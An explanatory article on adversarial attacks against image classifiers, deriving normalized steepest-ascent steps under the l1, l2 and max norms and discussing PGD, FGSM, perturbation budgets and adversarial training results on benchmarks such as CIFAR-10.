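# Normalized gradient steps as steepest descent under different norms, and their use in adversarial attacks

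## Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a standard example, from Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. When 0.005 times a carefully chosen noise image is added to the photograph, the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig.

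An attacker has to find adversarial noise among an enormous number of possible small changes to the input. The usual method is to compute the direction in which the model's error grows fastest and move the input a fixed distance that way. This direction depends on the norm, the measure of a change's size, so each norm has its own version of the step. Researchers call these normalized gradient steps.

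### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier assigns an input x to one of several classes. When the input is an image, x is a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel at each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so n is 3,072.

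The network turns x into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is its prediction. The loss, L(x), measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the correct class is "pig" and the network gives it 91%, the loss is about 0.09. Once the network gives "airliner" 99%, "pig" has at most 1% and the loss is at least 4.6.

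Attackers use the loss as an imperfect substitute for the predicted label, which changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 (the logarithm of 10) guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. A loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct answer. Between these values the answer can be right or wrong, so an attacker can raise the loss considerably without changing the label.

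In training, an engineer differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input x. The result is the input gradient g, which has one entry for each value in x. The i-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the i-th value increases. Computing g exactly requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights.

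### The attacker's problem

Write δ (delta) for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to x, and ε (epsilon) for the budget, the largest size that the perturbation may have. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm. For images there is one more condition, the pixel range: every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer an image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes both the norm and the radius ε part of the definition of an adversarial example. To call a model "robust" without giving the two is to leave the claim unfinished.

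Three norms do most of the work. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. The l2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ². The max norm, also written l∞, is the largest single |δᵢ|. The first two belong to the family of l_p norms,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p of 1 or more,

and the max norm is what this formula approaches as p grows without limit.

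The perturbations within the budget ε form a ball in the chosen norm. For an input with two values, the l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, at distance ε from the centre. The l2 ball is a disc, and the max-norm ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. At the square's corners, both values have changed by the full ε. As p increases from 1 to infinity, the lp ball grows from the diamond through the disc to the square.

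For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, the customary budgets are 12 in the l1 norm, 0.5 in the l2 norm and 8/255 in the max norm. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight brightness levels. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses all three budgets.

| Norm | Ball in two dimensions | Budget | Largest change to a single value | Change per value if spread evenly |
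|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | diamond | 12 | 1, the full pixel range | about 1/255 |
| l2 | disc | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2.3/255 |
| max | square | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

With the l1 budget, an attacker can turn four black pixels white by changing all three channels of each, which uses the whole budget. The max-norm budget rules this out because no value may move by more than eight levels, but it lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by eight levels at once. Such a perturbation has an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 budget, and an l2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 budget. None of the three sets of allowed perturbations contains another. The max norm therefore represents changing all pixels a little, the l1 norm represents changing a few pixels a lot, and the l2 norm falls between them.

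Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) stress in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that a perturbation with a given l1 norm can be concentrated on a few input values or spread thinly across many. Its distribution depends on how the attacker chooses the steps.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, takes its budgets of 0.5 and 8/255 from earlier work, on the reasoning that changes this small should leave the true label unchanged. A budget can be too large to be meaningful. An attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

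The norms are also a crude model of what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values, so the perturbation can be far over budget, but a person still sees the same object. Mądry and Kolter cite work showing that rotation and shifting were enough to fool leading vision models. Croce and colleagues accept the criticism and call robustness to small l_p perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

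### Why a raw gradient step has no fixed size

A deep network's loss is far too complicated to maximise exactly, so attackers replace it near x with a straight-line approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the inner product g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. Take an input with just two values, a loss of 0.2 and a gradient of (3, −4). Raising the first value by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 should add 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 to the loss, for a total of 0.31. The approximation is good for small δ and gets worse as δ grows.

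If an attack adds the gradient times a fixed step size to the input, the length of the perturbation depends on the length of the gradient. For a gradient of (3, −4), a step size of 1 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 5, which is ten times an l2 budget of 0.5 and puts both values outside the pixel range. A step size of 0.1 would use the budget exactly. But for a second input whose gradient is (0.003, −0.004), which has the same direction, a step size of 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 0.0005, a thousandth of the budget.

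Real gradients vary about as much. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a practical guide with code, reports input gradients of a CIFAR-10 network with Euclidean lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, and calls the attack that added them without rescaling "quite a failure". To move an image a distance of 0.5, an attacker must multiply the longest of these gradients by about 170 and the shortest by 250,000. Multiplying the longest by 250,000 gives a step of length 750, while two typical images are 18 to 40 apart.

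Attackers normalise the gradient partly because of how cross-entropy behaves. When the correct class already has a probability close to 1, the loss is almost flat and the gradient g is close to zero, however vulnerable the image is. The length of g is then a poor guide to how far to move, though its direction may still be good. The attacker therefore fixes the step size in advance and uses g only to choose the direction. Finding the best step of a fixed size in a given norm is a problem with an exact solution, which the next section derives.

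### Step, then project

One step across the whole budget relies on the straight-line approximation over the whole distance. Most strong attacks instead take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. They share a loop:

1. Compute the input gradient g at the current point, x + δ.
2. Add to δ a step of fixed size α, in a direction that suits the norm.
3. If δ has left the allowed set, replace it with the nearest allowed point.

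Each step replaces δ with Π(δ + α·s(g)), where s(g) is the normalised direction and Π is the projection from step 3. Π finds the nearest point in Euclidean distance, whichever norm sets the budget. For the max norm, it clips every entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255, if a value has already moved by 7/255 and the next step adds 2/255, the projection reduces the total from 9/255 to 8/255. For the l2 norm, it scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that. Projecting onto the l1 ball takes a little more computation.

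This loop is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because it descends on minus the loss, which means the attacker is increasing the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of 2/255 within a max-norm budget of 8/255. For l2 attacks, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps, each normalised to length 2.5ε/100. The steps cover 2.5ε in total, more than the ball's diameter of 2ε, so the attack can reach the boundary from any starting point inside the ball and then continue along it.

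The loss has many separate local maxima, so PGD may not find the worst allowed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This is decent evidence for their conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They concede that all 100,000 runs could have missed a narrow, much higher maximum.

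### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally, it would count only the inputs that no allowed perturbation can cause the model to misclassify, but computing this exactly is intractable in general. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. This hardly matters for ordinary models, since their measured robust accuracy can already be zero. The standard CIFAR-10 network they examine classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

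Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs that an attack makes afresh during training. Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, and it is the historical source of the framing used here:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ,

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above; the outer minimisation is training. The order matters. As the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out, the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights that the defender has settled on.

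Adversarial training reduces errors under attack but does not eliminate them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the chapter's small network misclassified 71% of images under a PGD attack after standard training, and 2.8% after adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has been much harder. With a max-norm budget of eight brightness levels per value, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tallied 98 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at the same budget. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

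Scores like these can be misleading when the attack relies on gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against max-norm attacks, and l2 PGD found almost no adversarial examples for it even at a budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change what digit a person would read. An attack that uses no gradients showed that the model was far less robust than this result suggested. PGD probably failed because the network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which left PGD without a useful gradient.

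Robustness in one norm does not reliably carry over to another. Yan and colleagues trained a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network against max-norm attacks only. With the ordinary SGD optimiser, it kept 45.81% accuracy under max-norm attack and 58.20% under l2 attack, but only 8.05% under l1 attack. Training on l1 attacks alone gave 53.05% accuracy under l1 attack and 17.10% under max-norm attack. Training on both kinds gave 40.84% under max-norm attack and 52.15% under l1 attack, about 5 points and 1 point below the networks trained on each kind alone.

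## Deriving the steepest step for any norm

Close to x, the loss is roughly L(x) + g·δ. The attacker cannot change L(x), so the problem comes down to

maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation δ that solves this is the steepest step, and the resulting g·δ is the first-order gain, the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts. Training a model uses the same step with a minus sign to lower the loss. Most of the theory comes from minimization and is older than deep learning. *Metric Gradient* (Yu, 2021) points to a 1945 paper on steepest descent by Leonid Kantorovich, who already recognized that the norm could be chosen, although many of his examples used Euclidean distance.

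The worked example below uses an input with two values, a gradient of g = (3, −4), and a budget of ε = 1. This budget would be far too large for an image, but it simplifies the arithmetic, and a smaller budget only shrinks the step in proportion.

### The dual norm

The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖∗, is the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. Some v reaches this value because the unit ball is closed and bounded and g·v is continuous in v. For an attacker, the dual norm is the most the linearised loss can rise per unit of budget.

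The largest value of g·δ over the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖∗. Substituting δ = εv turns the constraint into ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and the gain into ε(g·v). By definition, the largest value of g·v over these v is ‖g‖∗, which proves the result. The best δ is ε times the best v, so ε determines the length of the step but not its direction.

The same argument gives an inequality that holds for every g and δ:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖∗ ‖δ‖.

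*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for any norm, on matrices as well as vectors. Optimisation researchers call a routine that returns the best v, or its negative, a linear minimization oracle. Frank-Wolfe attacks use the same routine in a different loop.

In two dimensions, all perturbations δ with the same g·δ lie on a line perpendicular to g. As this line moves across the ball in the direction of g, the last point it touches is the steepest step. On the l2 disc, that point lies along g. On the max-norm square and the l1 diamond, it is usually a corner, which may be in a direction well away from g.

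### Three norms by hand

A max-norm constraint limits each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The attacker therefore sets each entry to ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each entry contributes ε|gᵢ|, for a total gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is ε times the l1 norm of g, so the l1 norm is the dual of the max norm. For g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the step is (1, −1) and the gain is 3 + 4 = 7.

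An l1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of the step's entries. Moving entry i by one unit in the direction of gᵢ's sign gains |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the whole step into the entry with the largest |gᵢ|. For g = (3, −4), the unit step is (0, −1) and the gain is 4. Splitting the step equally, as (0.5, −0.5), would gain only 3.5. The maximum gain is the largest |gᵢ|, so the dual of the l1 norm is the max norm.

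For the l2 norm, g·δ equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This is largest when θ is zero and ‖δ‖₂ = ε, so the step is εg/‖g‖₂. The gain is then ε‖g‖₂, which means the l2 norm is its own dual. In the example, the step is (0.6, −0.8) and the gain is 5, the Euclidean length of g.

### Hölder's inequality and the general formula

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the norm limits the entries jointly, and each further increase in one entry uses up more of that limit than the last. The best step therefore falls between putting all the change in one entry and changing every entry by the same amount. Finding it takes a second exponent, q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, q is 1.5 when p is 3, and 2 when p is 2. Equivalently, q − 1 = q/p, or p(q − 1) = q.

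Hölder's inequality states that

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive the steepest step by finding when the two sides of the inequality are equal. Proving the inequality helps show where that condition comes from.

The proof starts from a fact about two non-negative numbers a and b, known as Young's inequality:

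ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q.

If either number is zero, this is obvious. Otherwise, the right-hand side is a weighted average of a^p and b^q, with weights 1/p and 1/q. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The average of the logarithms is log a + log b, which is the logarithm of the left-hand side. The two sides are equal only if a^p = b^q.

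Now apply this to every entry, with a = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖ₚ and b = |gᵢ|/‖g‖_q, and add up the results. The a^p terms sum to 1 and so do the b^q terms, which makes the right-hand side 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying through by the two norms gives

|g₁δ₁| + … + |gₙδₙ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ.

Since g·δ is at most the sum on the left, Hölder's inequality follows.

An attacker who wants equality has to meet two conditions. Each δᵢ must have the same sign as gᵢ, so that no term works against the others, and a^p must equal b^q in every entry. With the whole budget in use, ‖δ‖ₚ = ε, and the second condition reads

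(|δᵢ|/ε)^p = (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^q.

Taking the p-th root produces the exponent q/p, which is q − 1. The steepest step is therefore

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

Raising |δᵢ| to the power p turns the exponent q − 1 into p(q − 1) = q, so the sum of |δᵢ|^p is ε^p times the sum of |gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^q. That second sum is 1, so the p-norm of δ is exactly ε. The gain is the sum of gᵢδᵢ, which is ε‖g‖_q^q/‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q. This equals Hölder's upper bound, so no allowed perturbation gives a larger gain, and the dual of l_p is l_q.

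For p = 3 and g = (3, −4), the q-norm is (3^1.5 + 4^1.5)^(2/3), or about 5.58. The step is (√(3/5.58), −√(4/5.58)), about (0.733, −0.846). The cubes of its absolute values add up to 1, and its gain is 3 × 0.733 + 4 × 0.846 = 5.58. The denominator is the q-norm of g, even though the budget is in the p-norm. This is easy to get wrong in code, and dividing by the 3-norm here would give a perturbation about 11% over budget.

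| p | q | Steepest step for g = (3, −4), ε = 1 | First-order gain | Smaller change as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | (0, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | (0.445, −0.791) | 4.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (0.733, −0.846) | 5.58 | 0.87 |
| ∞ | 1 | (1, −1) | 7 | 1 |

The last column follows from the exponent, since q − 1 = 1/(p − 1). If one gradient entry is ten times another, the l2 step changes the corresponding input values in the same ratio. A larger p reduces this ratio, to the square root of ten (about 3.2) at p = 3 and to about 1.3 at p = 11. A smaller p increases it, to 100 at p = 1.5 and to ten billion at p = 1.1.

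The gains in the table grow with p only because the ball of allowed changes grows too. *TUON* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for language models, includes the general rule that enlarging this ball never decreases the dual norm. In practice each norm has its own budget, so the table doesn't show that max-norm attacks are stronger in general.

The budget that allows the largest first-order gain depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the image. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for the max norm. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude c, the gain is 12c for l1, about 28c for l2 and about 96c for the max norm. If only one entry is nonzero, with magnitude c, the order reverses. The gain is then about 0.03c for the max norm, 0.5c for l2 and up to c for l1, where the pixel range is the limit.

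A norm outside the l_p family needs its own calculation, though sometimes a change of units is enough. Suppose that changes to the first value count double, so that the size of δ is √(4δ₁² + δ₂²). If we set u₁ = 2δ₁ and u₂ = δ₂, the ball becomes a disc again and the gain becomes 1.5u₁ − 4u₂. We can then find u with the Euclidean rule and convert back to get δ ≈ (0.176, −0.936), with a gain of 4.27. The attacker still changes the first value, but much less than before.

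### Limits, zeros and ties

The l_p formula also gives the three steps found by hand. At p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1, so the step is εg/‖g‖₂. As p grows without limit, q − 1 falls to 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the step has size ε in every entry where g is nonzero, and only the sign of g matters. As p falls to 1, q − 1 grows without limit, and the step shrinks to 0 in every entry where g is below its largest magnitude. If k entries tie for the largest magnitude, Roth and colleagues show that the step has size ε/k in each.

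For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the ball has no flat sides, so any nonzero gradient has exactly one steepest step. The square and the diamond have flat sides. When the sliding line from the earlier picture is parallel to a side, it touches the whole side, so every point on that side is an equally good step.

In the max norm this happens when gᵢ is zero. Changing that input value then has no first-order effect, so any δᵢ between −ε and ε is optimal. Numerical software usually defines sign(0) as 0, so the value doesn't change. With an l1 budget, it happens when several entries of g tie for the largest absolute value. For g = (4, −4) and ε = 1, the steps (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5) all gain 4, as does any other weighted average of the first two. If g is zero, every allowed perturbation is optimal in every norm, with a gain of zero.

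Leplat and colleagues cover all of these cases with one statement, that the best unit-size directions are the slopes of the dual norm at g. If gᵢ increases by a tiny amount h, the gain of a fixed direction v rises by h·vᵢ, so wherever the dual norm is smooth, its gradient must be the best direction. For l2, for example, the gradient of √(g₁² + g₂²) is g/‖g‖₂. At a zero or a tie, the dual norm has a kink, like |t| at t = 0. There it has a range of slopes, called subgradients, and each one gives a steepest direction.

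Near a tie, a small change in the gradient can make the step jump, so near-ties matter even though exact ties may be rare in practice. If the gradient changes from (0.001, −4) to (−0.001, −4), the max-norm step flips its first entry from +1 to −1. If it changes from (3.99, −4) to (4.01, −4), the l1 step switches from changing the second input value to changing the first. The predicted gain hardly changes in either case. An iterated method can therefore push a value back and forth across a point where its gradient entry changes sign. Leplat and colleagues study this behaviour in minimisation and propose damping it by replacing the full ±1 with zero or a fraction after such a crossing.

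Another way to find the steepest step is to multiply the raw gradient g by a very large number α and project the result onto the ball, taking the nearest point in Euclidean distance. Roth and colleagues prove that this point approaches the steepest step as α grows. The squared distance from a point δ of the ball to αg is ‖δ‖₂² − 2α(g·δ) plus a constant. For large α the second term outweighs the first, so minimising the distance means maximising g·δ. With g = (3, −4) and α = 10, the raw step is (30, −40), and its nearest point is (1, −1) in the square, (0.6, −0.8) in the disc and (0, −1) in the diamond. At a small α the results can differ. With α = 0.5, the nearest point of the diamond to (1.5, −2) is (0.25, −0.75).

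### Normalized and scaled steps

"Steepest descent" can refer to either of two steps, which have the same direction but different lengths. The normalized step has a length fixed in advance. The unnormalized step, or scaled step, is the normalized step multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient. TTIC's *Steepest Descent and Descent Lemmas* (2026), lecture notes for a course on convex optimization, defines both, and Boyd and Vandenberghe's standard textbook, *Convex Optimization*, makes the same distinction.

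The scaled step comes from replacing the hard budget with a penalty. Suppose that nothing limits δ but that size has a price, and the attacker wants to

maximise g·δ − ‖δ‖²/(2η),

where a larger η makes size cheaper. Write δ = rv, with length r and a direction v of norm 1. The expression becomes r(g·v) − r²/(2η). Whatever r is, the best v is the one that maximises g·v, which is the steepest direction again. That leaves r‖g‖∗ − r²/(2η), a downward parabola in r that peaks at r = η‖g‖∗. The solution is the steepest direction times η‖g‖∗.

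| Norm | Normalized step, ε = 1 | Scaled step, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| max | (1, −1) | (0.7, −0.7) |
| l2 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| l1 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

For l2, the scaled step is ηg, so ordinary gradient descent is steepest descent with a squared Euclidean penalty. For the max norm, the scaled step is η‖g‖₁ sign(g). *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) derives this version and treats the factor ‖g‖₁ as something the step size can absorb. This is true of a single step, but ‖g‖₁ changes across steps and images, so a constant step size cannot absorb it.

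*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) calls the two methods constrained and regularized steepest descent, after the problems they solve. The regularized problem suits training, where the weights can change by any amount but curvature makes the straight-line approximation fail over long distances. The penalty accounts for that curvature. If the gradient changes by at most K (in the dual norm) per unit of distance, a step with η = 1/K lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖∗²/(2K), as Balles and colleagues show. The scaled step also shrinks as the gradient does, which lets the method settle at a minimum.

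The normalized step is the natural choice for an attacker with a fixed budget. Its first-order gain is the inner product of g with the step, which takes almost no extra computation.

### Why the step uses the whole budget

Any perturbation that has a positive first-order gain and lies strictly inside the ball can be improved by scaling it up to the boundary. For example, if it uses only 80% of the budget, multiplying it by 1.25 keeps it within the ball and raises the gain by a quarter. So if g is not zero, every maximiser of the linearised loss lies on the boundary of the ball.

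The result extends to any convex loss, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Any line through a perturbation inside the ball crosses the boundary at two points, and by convexity the loss at one of them is at least as high as the loss at the perturbation. A convex loss can reach its maximum inside the ball only if it is constant over the whole ball.

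On the square and the diamond, a convex loss reaches its maximum at a corner. Any other boundary point lies on a line segment within a side, and moving along that segment in the better direction cannot lower the loss. Repeating this leads to a corner. The argument doesn't identify which corner is best, and the max-norm ball for a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 of them. If the loss is linear, the signs of g give the best corner, but a curved convex loss may be highest at a different one.

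Many neural networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into cells, and Roth and colleagues explain that its class scores are linear in x within each cell. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss is convex in x within a cell. If the whole ball fits inside one cell, some worst perturbation therefore lies on the ball's boundary. If the ball crosses into other cells, this is no longer guaranteed.

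For some models, such as linear classifiers with two classes, the steepest step maximises the loss exactly for any budget ε. Such a classifier computes a single score that is linear in the input, and its loss increases monotonically as that score moves towards the wrong class. Maximising the loss is therefore the same as maximising a linear function.

A perturbation can use the whole max-norm budget without achieving the largest possible gain. The max norm is the size of the largest change to any entry, so it reaches ε as soon as one entry changes by ε. For g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the perturbation (1, 0) uses the full budget but gains 3 out of a possible 7. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, changing only one of the 3,072 values by 8/255 is enough to reach the limit.

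The boundary ratio, the share of pixels whose change has reached ε, is a stricter measure. For a linear loss with no zero entries in g, the best perturbation under the l∞ norm has a boundary ratio of 100%, because the norm limits each entry separately and changing any entry by less than ε leaves the loss lower than it could be. This does not carry over to other norms. With an l2 budget of ε, one entry can change by the full ε only if all the others stay at zero.

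In the max norm, clipping the perturbed input to the pixel range from 0 to 1 still gives the best allowed perturbation of the linearised loss, since each entry moves as far as it can. In l2, clipping does not always give the best allowed perturbation. For example, if both input values are already 1, the step (0.6, −0.8) clips to (0, −0.8) and gains 3.2. Since the first value cannot rise, the best step is (0, −1), which changes only the second value and gains 4.

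### Where the full step overshoots

The rule can fail even for a one-dimensional loss. Let the loss change by δ − 2δ² for a perturbation δ, and let the budget ε be 0.5. The gradient at the starting point is 1, so the steepest step is 0.5, with a predicted gain of 0.5. The actual gain is 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. The best perturbation is 0.25, which uses half the budget and gains 0.125. Because the loss curves downwards, the full step overshoots the maximum and returns the loss to its original value.

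Taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time mostly fixes the problem. Normalized steps of 0.1 take the attacker to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, where the gradient is negative. Because the step length is fixed, the attack then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. The gain at both points is 0.12, just short of the maximum. A step proportional to the gradient would do better here. The gradient changes by 4 per unit of distance, so η = 1/4 reaches the maximum at 0.25 in one step.

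With a second input value, a perturbation can reach the norm limit without changing every entry by ε. If the loss changes by δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₂², the best perturbation within a max-norm budget of ε = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.25), which changes only the first entry by ε. A boundary ratio below 100% therefore does not prove that an attack has failed to find the maximum.

The maximum error depends on curvature. Let K again be the most that the gradient can change, measured in the dual norm, per unit of distance. TTIC's notes prove that the straight-line approximation is wrong by at most Kε²/2 anywhere in the ball. The steepest step therefore gains at least ε‖g‖∗ − Kε²/2, and no allowed perturbation gains more than ε‖g‖∗ + Kε²/2, so the single step falls short of the true maximum by at most Kε².

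Two thresholds follow:

- If ε is below 2‖g‖∗/K, the steepest step is sure to raise the loss.
- If ε is at most ‖g‖∗/K, the gradient cannot fall to zero anywhere inside the ball, so the maximum must lie on the boundary.

In the one-dimensional example, ‖g‖∗ is 1 and K is 4, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.25, and both are exact. The full step stops gaining anything when the budget reaches 0.5, and the best perturbation leaves the boundary once the budget exceeds 0.25.

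When the model classifies an input confidently, the gradient is close to zero, and both thresholds shrink with it unless the curvature is equally small across the ball. The attacker may still succeed with a full step, but the first-order argument no longer explains why.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) show in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* that, for the max norm and l2, the loss after the steepest step differs from both the highest loss in the ball and L(x) + ε‖g‖∗ by terms of order ε². Halving a small ε halves the predicted gain but divides the error by about four, so the step becomes nearly optimal as ε goes to zero.

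We can't tell from the bound whether 8/255 is small enough, because the constant in front of ε² depends on the network and the image, and the proof gives no value for it. The proof also uses a Taylor expansion, which assumes a smooth loss, but the gradient of a ReLU network can jump from one linear region to the next. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around the data than normally trained ones, so the steepest step should be more accurate on these networks, which are also the hardest to break.

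A single-step attack raises the loss on each example to about L(x) + ε‖g‖∗, so training on the perturbed examples is nearly the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g. Finlay and colleagues prove this equivalence up to terms of order ε². The penalty uses the l1 norm of g for max-norm steps and the l2 norm for Euclidean steps.

Their experiments suggest that attacks work better when the step matches the norm. They ran seven attacks against networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Repeated sign steps were the most effective attack when they measured perturbations in the max norm, and repeated Euclidean steps were the most effective when they measured in l2. The ranking was the same on every model and defence they studied.

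The training results only partly match the theory. Under an l2 attack of size 0.1, an undefended 34-layer network misclassified 54% of CIFAR-10 images. Training on sign steps cut this to 24.6%, and training on Euclidean steps cut it to 13.5%, as the theory would suggest. But for all three architectures, the median perturbation needed for a max-norm attack to fool the network was also larger after training on Euclidean steps than after training on sign steps. This may be because all the training perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.01, and a sign step has the smallest max norm of all perturbations with a given Euclidean length. The sign steps used in training therefore changed each value by only about 0.00018, or a twentieth of one brightness level, which made them very weak max-norm attacks.

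## The max norm: the gradient sign attack and its repeated form

With a max-norm budget, the steepest step is ε sign(g). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes one gradient computation per image. Earlier attacks ran a general-purpose optimiser on each image, which was too slow to use during training.

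If no entry of g is zero, the perturbation is at a corner of the max-norm ball, which is a cube in n dimensions. A gradient entry of 0.000001 changes its pixel by the same amount as an entry of 10.

### Where one step is exact

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b and predicts its sign. Its margin on an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The FGSM step, −εy sign(w), lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation in the cube can. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the classifier withstands every attack within the budget if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, and fails if the margin is smaller. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point out that the stronger attacks developed for deep networks bring no improvement here, because FGSM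 already finds an optimal perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. (Anyone who checks the derivation in the paper will find the linear step printed as sign(w), without the ε. The formula for networks has it.)

With ten classes, a single step is no longer exact even for a linear model. The cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions towards nine wrong classes, and usually no single perturbation aligns with all of them. An attacker can make the attack exact again by trying nine steps, ε sign(wⱼ − w_y) for each wrong class j, where wⱼ and w_y are the weights of class j and the correct class. If any perturbation in the cube can raise the score of class j above that of the correct class, the step for class j does.

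The 2014 results on neural networks are now mostly of historical interest, since the networks were undefended and the allowed perturbations were large. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

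### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas the usual explanation at the time was that they are extremely nonlinear. A sign step changes a linear score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of input values. The change in the score therefore grows with n even though the limit ε on each value stays the same. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, which allows each value to change by at most eight brightness levels, the score moves by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 47 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values).

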